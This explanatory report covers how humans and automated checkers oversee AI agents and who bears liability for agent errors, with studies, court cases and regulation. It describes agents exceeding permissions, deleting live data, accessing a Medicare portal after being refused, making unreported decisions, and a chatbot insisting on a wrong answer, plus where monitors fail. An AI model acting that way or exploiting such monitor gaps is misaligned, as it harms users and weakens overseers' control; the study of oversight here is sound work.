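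Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking a supervisor whether she is sure would therefore have caught few of these misses. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

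Skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but these groups are very small. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In a real office, the gap between failures would usually be much longer than one task, since few firms would keep an agent that failed on four of every six tasks.

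Human approval caught few dangerous commands in a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

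The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own data might do better. The testers who click fastest may also reach 50 requests soonest, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the result to justify asking users for fewer approvals, and would have had less reason to publicise the opposite finding. But 13.6% is so low that approval would remain a weak safeguard even if people at work did several times better.

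Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans give them more to disagree with and come up far less often. The manager overseeing the invoice agent would probably do more good by reading one list of the customers the agent plans to contact than by approving 40 database searches.

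A better display of the agent's work helps less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders and in 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to the basket, when the basket held only two.

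The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

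Given these experiments, the assumption that a supervisor catches 90% of failures looks optimistic. If she caught 39%, as in the programming study, the $53 task in the earlier example would cost about $136. Reminders may be easier to check than code, so a firm shouldn't assume 39% either.

### Twice as much code to review

The best evidence on what happens when supervisors' workload grows comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests (proposals to change the main version of the code) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

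In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI alone raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

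| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reverts of earlier changes | Low | Slightly lower |

There were many more pull requests, and people commented on a smaller share of them. The number with a written human comment still grew by roughly two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

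A revert undoes a change already in the main version. Reverts did not become more common, which suggests that weaker review did not let through a lot of obviously broken code. The merge rate, which the researchers call essentially flat despite a small decline, is weaker evidence of quality because a reviewer who approves everything would also keep it high.

Flat revert rates don't show that review was as good as before. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and prefer undoing the change to repairing it. A defect that surfaces a year later, or code that becomes hard to maintain, wouldn't show up in the revert rate. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. Developers weren't noticeably more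 likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring.

Another possibility is that human review had never caught many defects at this firm, so losing some of it did little harm. The firm could test this by tracing later failures back to individual changes and comparing changes that a person reviewed with similar ones that no person did. Either way, the firm is unusual in that it put no limit on what developers spent on AI. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

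Review practices vary more in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 AI-related repositories. About 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use received a formal review from someone other than the author. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate was below 30%. Heavy users of agents may therefore account for most of the unreviewed code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

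Reviewing AI-written code is no less work than reviewing code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. At He and colleagues' firm, the number of rounds didn't change, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

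### Narrower permissions and reversible actions

Supervisors' attention is scarce and unreliable, so the most dependable remedies are the ones that require the least of it. Narrower permissions and reversible actions reduce *L*, the loss from a failure that the supervisor misses.

If the invoice agent can't delete records, nobody has to catch a deletion before it happens. Replit made this kind of change when it separated development databases from live ones. The evidence for such limits comes mostly from incidents that a tighter limit would clearly have prevented, rather than from experiments that measure how many losses the limits prevent.

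The drawback of a sandbox is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs new settings, and that the sandbox's isolation breaks down when a task needs network access. Users who tire of the restrictions loosen them. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permission rules for commands, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A firm can avoid this by having an administrator set the limits instead of each user, but the administrator then has to handle requests for exceptions.

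When actions can be undone, people can check the work later and less often. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check on each edit, because a developer can see and undo the changes using the project's saved history. In the autonomy study, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 calls would contain about eight irreversible ones, and a person could review those far more carefully than all 1,000.

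The proportion would be much higher for an invoice agent, whose main job is to send emails. The firm could hold each email in an outbox for an hour so that someone could cancel it. But the delay is useful only if someone checks the outbox, and payments and messages to emergency services can't always wait.

### Automated tests

Failed tests help supervisors notice errors. In the programming study, participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed. Tests also take little effort to repeat, so they lower *v* as well as raising *d*.

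Tests catch only what someone thought to test, however, and a pass can make people less careful about the rest. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers sometimes treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, to cope with code that was hard to review. The silent defects in the programming study had passed every check. For invoices, the most valuable tests cover the costliest mistakes, such as a wrong amount or a bill the customer has already paid.

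### Escalation when confidence is low

An agent can also hand difficult cases to a person, and Claude Code already does something like this. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

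Escalation depends on the agent's ability to identify its own failures. Suppose it does 100 tasks, fails 10 and refers the 20 it is least sure about to the manager. Those 20 might include 8 of the failures if the agent's confidence is informative, but only about 2 if it is no better than chance. The manager does the same amount of work either way. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at telling which of their answers were wrong. A firm should therefore add fixed rules, such as referring every disputed bill or any amount above $5,000, however confident the agent is.

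An early referral is also more useful than a late one. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, because one early error can force a restart.

### A second model as checker

A second model can check every action. In the test with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89.0%, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Letting either the checker or the tester veto a command would have stopped 943, so adding these human approvers would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

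The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but real mistakes can be subtler. In an earlier evaluation, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. The company advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

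The checker also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and when harmful actions are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the correct blocks. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 are harmful. The checker would block about 8 of those and 40 harmless ones. If every block went to a person, five out of six would be false alarms, and the reviewer might soon start approving blocked actions by habit. Claude Code sends fewer blocks to a person by having the agent look for a safer approach first, and it falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

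Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. The automatic checker may not account for the whole difference, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checking is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the harmful commands. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

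This checker looks for dangerous actions and doesn't judge whether the work is right. It could easily pass an email that asks the wrong customer for $400, which isn't dangerous in the way deleting a database is. Evidence that AI reviewers can judge the work is weaker. At the firm He and colleagues studied, AI review spread to 84% of pull requests with no rise in reverts, but the study didn't measure what the AI reviewers caught. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review helped with quality and speed. But those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because the busiest teams are most likely to adopt it.

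A checker can also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both run on the same model, and it may miss choices the agent never reported, such as assuming that "overdue" means 30 days. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can find important decisions an agent made without telling the user, and point to evidence the user can check.

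### Measuring the supervisor

A firm rarely knows *d*, the share of failures its supervisors catch, because it doesn't hear about many of the failures they miss. It can estimate *d* by planting errors, as Anthropic did. If a clerk reviews 200 reminders a week, the firm could add five that state a wrong amount or ask for payment of a bill the customer has already paid, and have a script hold back any of these she approves. After four weeks it would have 20 results. If she caught eight, *d* would be about 0.4, though with so few cases it could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6.

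Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own, so they should imitate mistakes it has made. The firm should also tell the clerk about the scheme in advance, since she will probably look more carefully if she knows that some of the reminders are wrong. The planted errors will also give her regular practice at finding failures, which a good agent seldom produces.

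## Who answers for what an agent does

When an agent makes a mistake and its supervisor misses it, somebody has to bear the loss. So far, courts have settled such disputes mostly under existing contract, negligence and consumer law. Governments have begun to write rules specifically for agents, but few are binding yet.

A single loss can involve five parties: the model developer, the provider of the harness or tools, the deployer, the user who instructs the agent, and whoever is harmed, often a customer who never agreed to deal with an agent. The model and the harness often come from different companies, because most of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index run on models from a few developers.

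### One wrong refund

Suppose a firm owes a customer a refund of $4,000, and its agent sends the money to another customer with a similar name. The firm still owes the first customer the refund under their contract, and she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The firm can ask the second customer to return the money, since most legal systems let people recover mistaken payments. If he has gone bankrupt, the firm may never get it back.

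The firm might then turn to its supplier. *AI agent liability*, by the Australian law firm Astris Law, points out that a supplier's terms don't bind the deployer's customers or a regulator, and usually shift the risk of the agent's outputs onto the deployer. Many software contracts also cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a firm paying $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, and only if the supplier broke the contract. If the supplier never promised an error rate, it hasn't broken the contract merely because the agent makes errors.

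Negligence doesn't require a contract. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. A negligence claim is hard to make against the model developer, because many courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no dealings with the defendant. The developer would also argue that the firm chose to let the agent make payments unchecked.

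Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not data used for professional purposes or a purely financial loss like the refund. So a family could claim if its agent deleted its photographs, but a company in PocketOS's position could not. The family would still have to show that the agent was defective, which isn't obvious when every model makes some mistakes.

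| Route | What the claimant must show | The wrong refund | A deleted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A broken promise | The customer recovers from the firm; the firm recovers little from its supplier | Depends on what the supplier promised about backups |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care that caused the loss | Hard against the developer | Easier if a supplier made it possible to wipe the backups by accident |
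| EU product liability | A defect that caused a kind of harm the directive covers | Not covered | Covered only for private data |

Reliability figures matter most in negligence cases. A firm would find it hard to argue that it had been careful if it gave payment access to an agent it knew failed one task in three. Testing the agent on the firm's own invoices, and planting errors to see whether supervisors caught them, would give the firm evidence of care to show a judge.

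### Firms and their chatbots

The best-known ruling concerns Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could claim the reduction afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia awarded him $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

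Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from an agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against the rest of the airline's website.

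*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is usually cited for the rule that a firm answers for its chatbot, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the judgment directly affects only that case. The ruling is also limited because the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could at least contest that point, although it still couldn't blame the chatbot.

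Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since reached a similar result. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), it held a medical practice liable for misleading commercial claims that the chatbot on its website made to consumers. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party.

A Chinese court decided in favour of a company whose AI gave false information. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI platform about universities for his sibling's application, and it gave the wrong location for one university's main campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered to bet 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the promise expressed no legal intent, so the developer didn't have to pay (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*).

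The two results can be reconciled. Air Canada's chatbot was telling customers about the airline's own fares, whereas Liang asked a general chatbot about another organisation's campus. The Hangzhou court also treated generative AI as a service rather than a product, which meant that liability depended on fault. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains that providers must still take reasonable technical measures to improve accuracy, correct errors and tell users about the system's limits. In another Chinese case, a platform whose AI search produced false and defamatory information could not escape liability by blaming the technology. A firm whose invoice agent offered a customer 10% off would therefore be unwise to rely on the Liang ruling.

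### Agents that act for their users

These cases concern what a chatbot told someone. An agent can also accept terms, place orders and log in to accounts, and then the dispute may be about whose act it was.

In law, an agent is a person or company that can make commitments on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The British law firm Cripps argues in *Artificial acceptance* that an AI system can't be an agent in this sense because it has no legal identity. The firm regards it as an instrument, so the person who deploys it is bound by the terms it accepts, as long as the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. Meng reports in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* that some Chinese providers' terms instead make the AI a legal agent and the user its principal, so that everything the AI does counts as the user's own act.

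Both approaches leave the user with the risk, although a consumer usually knows far less than the provider about how often the agent makes mistakes. Meng considers Chinese law unsettled on this point. The responsible party is even harder to identify when people install an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own computers, or when employees set one up without telling their employer.

American courts have begun to rule on AI agents specifically. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over the Assistant in its Comet browser. At a user's request, the Assistant logged in to the user's Amazon account to browse and buy. Amazon complained that the Assistant broke the site's terms by not identifying itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district court ordered a temporary stop, reasoning that the users' permission didn't count as Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules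 on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that order. It held that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. Part of the court's reasoning, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), was that the Assistant can't operate wholly independently of the user and Perplexity, because it takes screenshots, sends them to the company's servers and gets instructions back.

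The ruling interprets a computer-intrusion statute at an early stage of one case, and it doesn't decide who pays if the Assistant orders the wrong television. Its reasoning also depends on the user having sent the agent to Amazon, so it would be harder to apply to the Medicare breach, in which an agent turned to the portal after another source had refused it.

Agency law can also expose the supplier to liability. A court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells human resources software, on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers, according to PYMNTS. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable. If the theory succeeds, a rejected job applicant could recover damages from a supplier she has no contract with, and suppliers would have a stronger reason to measure how their agents behave.

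### China's Opinions on agents

China has issued the most detailed government document on agents. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other central bodies published *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, which supports the AI Plus programme. Geopolitechs' *China’s first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation.

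The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This covers both software and robots, and the text mentions embodied agents for warehouses, cleaning and disaster rescue. The definition excludes a script that only fills in a form letter, because it makes no decisions.

The most original part of the Opinions divides decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. For an invoice agent, a firm might reserve the decision to write off a debt for itself, require authorisation for each batch of reminders, and let the agent look up addresses freely. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between the groups but leave for later which actual decisions belong in each.

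Users must also keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over its autonomous actions. The final say is workable for a draft or a booking that the user can cancel, but it means little in practice for a payment that has already left the account.

The duties depend on the risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. In office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow the rules of platforms and industry bodies. An invoice agent would probably fall under these lighter rules. The Opinions also call for safeguards in the software, records that let investigators trace what an agent did, and protection against manipulated data and faulty add-ons.

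About half the text promotes agents. It lists 19 uses in five areas:

| Area | Uses |
|---|---|
| Research | Scientific exploration; help with research and development |
| Industry | Manufacturing, energy and resources, transport, farming, finance |
| Consumption | Phones and other devices, culture and tourism, commercial services |
| Public welfare | Education, healthcare, employment services, information services |
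| Government | Administrative services, courts, public safety, city management, public tenders |

Healthcare, transport and public safety are on this list, and the Opinions also support mandatory standards for them. So the government is encouraging agents in some of the sectors where it expects mistakes to be most serious. Geopolitechs calls this approach "deploy first, govern along the way".

### Whether the Opinions are law

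The Opinions contain no starting date and no penalties. Xinhua, the state news agency, describes them as guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Legal 500 classes them as a policy document and says China has no dedicated regulatory rules for agents yet. Meng goes further, saying they give companies clear boundaries and provide a basis for enforcement. The text mostly instructs government bodies to develop rules, though Meng may be right about how officials will use it.

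China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms. The claim that the Opinions became enforceable on that date confuses the two documents. The rules, a formal order that five agencies issued on 10 April, cover AI companions and similar services. They exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as automated customer service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They would not cover an ordinary invoice agent either.

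Companies in China still have binding duties when they use agents. The country's laws on personal information, data and network security apply to agents as they do to other software. Since March 2026, developers have also needed an outside ethics review for some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health.

In July a national standards committee published a security guide advising organisations to assess an agent before using it, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes guides of this type as practical guidance, not binding regulation. A series of seven national documents also gives technical guidance, covering how agents from different makers identify themselves, describe their abilities and find one another. A binding law may follow, since the State Council's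 legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation.

### Singapore, the United States and the European Union

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, four months before China's Opinions. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls China's approach top-down and Singapore's bottom-up. The Singapore framework is voluntary, but ordinary law still applies to organisations that ignore it. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, test it and tell users what it can do.

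The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on how to secure agents and verify their identities. NIST doesn't regulate companies, so its standards bind a firm only if a contract or law adopts them. They could still influence a negligence case, because a court may consider industry standards when deciding what care was reasonable.

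The EU's AI Act is binding but has no separate category for agents. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, whether the system is an agent or something simpler. An agent that assesses a private person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that chases business debts does not become high-risk merely because it acts by itself.

Providers of high-risk systems must ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and state the accuracy figures in the instructions. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

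| Rules | Binding? | Who has to act | Required level of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Opinions | No | Mainly regulators, who are to prepare further measures | None stated |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that choose to follow it | None stated |
| NIST's standards work | No | Anyone who adopts the standards | None so far |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy, with published figures but no general minimum |

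Only the EU requires a reliability figure, and it lets the provider propose the appropriate level. The EU AI Act also requires robustness, but buyers who need to know how consistently an agent performs will have to ask for a measure such as pass^k in their contracts.

### What developers disclose

Buyers can't rely on published information either. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues compiled from public documents and correspondence with developers, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents and no outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it.

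Evaluating the model alone is a poor substitute for evaluating the whole agent, because the harness determines what the model can reach. A developer that publishes no report may still have tested its agent, and large customers may see the results under confidentiality agreements. An injured third party would not see them before a lawsuit, and might not see them even then.

The index describes products at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include anything developers have published since. Its figures are still a useful baseline for later editions, especially if disclosure remains voluntary.

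### Certification on the model of aviation

Lawsuits give firms little reason to make their agents reliable when each customer's loss is small. Suppose an agent's error costs 1,000 customers $650 each, about the sum Moffatt won, and one in a hundred of them sues successfully. The customers lose $650,000 in total, but the firm pays only $6,500. Paying those claims would be cheaper for the firm than fixing a serious fault.

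Aviation has safeguards that don't depend on lawsuits. Regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers and must approve significant design changes. Accident investigators publish their findings but don't decide liability. Pilots and other staff can report near misses in confidence, so others can learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. Certifying agents would give buyers evidence they can't easily collect themselves, and incident reports would show which failures recur across firms. China's Opinions move toward certification by encouraging third-party testing and mutual recognition of certificates.

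The main objection to certifying agents is that they change too fast and have too many uses. A leading AI model may have a successor within months, whereas an aircraft design stays in service for decades. ShellBench alone involved 60 pairings of model and harness, and each deployer adds its own instructions, data and permissions. A certificate for one pairing would be little evidence of how another would behave, and it might be out of date before a regulator issued it.

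Developers also can't yet show that an agent meets aviation's standard of reliability, because no one can take a language model apart and calculate its failure rate from its parts. Aircraft engineers use the known failure rates of parts, and the backups for each part, to calculate that an aircraft has less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Test flights couldn't show this, since it would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or over 340,000 years for a single plane.

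These objections are strong against certifying agents in general, but weaker against certifying a narrow use. A regulator or insurer could approve an agent to refund up to $200, and only to the card the customer originally used. The harness can enforce both limits with ordinary code, which doesn't change when the developer updates the model. A tester could then repeat a fixed set of trials for each new version. As with the picking robot, showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without an error, but the ShellBench team ran many times that many within a month.

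The certificate's value would still depend on how closely the trials resembled the firm's own refunds. The tester would have to keep some trials private, as the Berkeley group does. A firm that wanted its agent to use discretion with unusual complaints couldn't describe the job narrowly enough for this kind of approval.

Incident reporting works much better when systems change quickly. American robotaxi companies have had to report crashes since 2021 while constantly updating their cars' software, and those reports made the comparisons with human drivers possible. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, normally within 15 days. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after discovering it, and a similar deadline for agents in general would have shortened that delay.

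Reports about agents would need a definition of an incident, and it is easier to define one for a crash than for a misleading email. They would also need to include the number of relevant runs, which is missing from today's incident figures. Companies may resist giving a regulator evidence that customers could use against them. Confidential reporting of near misses would reduce that fear, but people who have suffered a loss should still be able to see the records of their own case.

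Reporting could start with a short list of events that are hard to dispute, such as an agent deleting live data, sending money to the wrong person or entering a system without permission. Regulators could use these reports to decide which narrow uses need certification. Until they do, a deployer that wants a minimum level of reliability has to write it into the contract and test for it.
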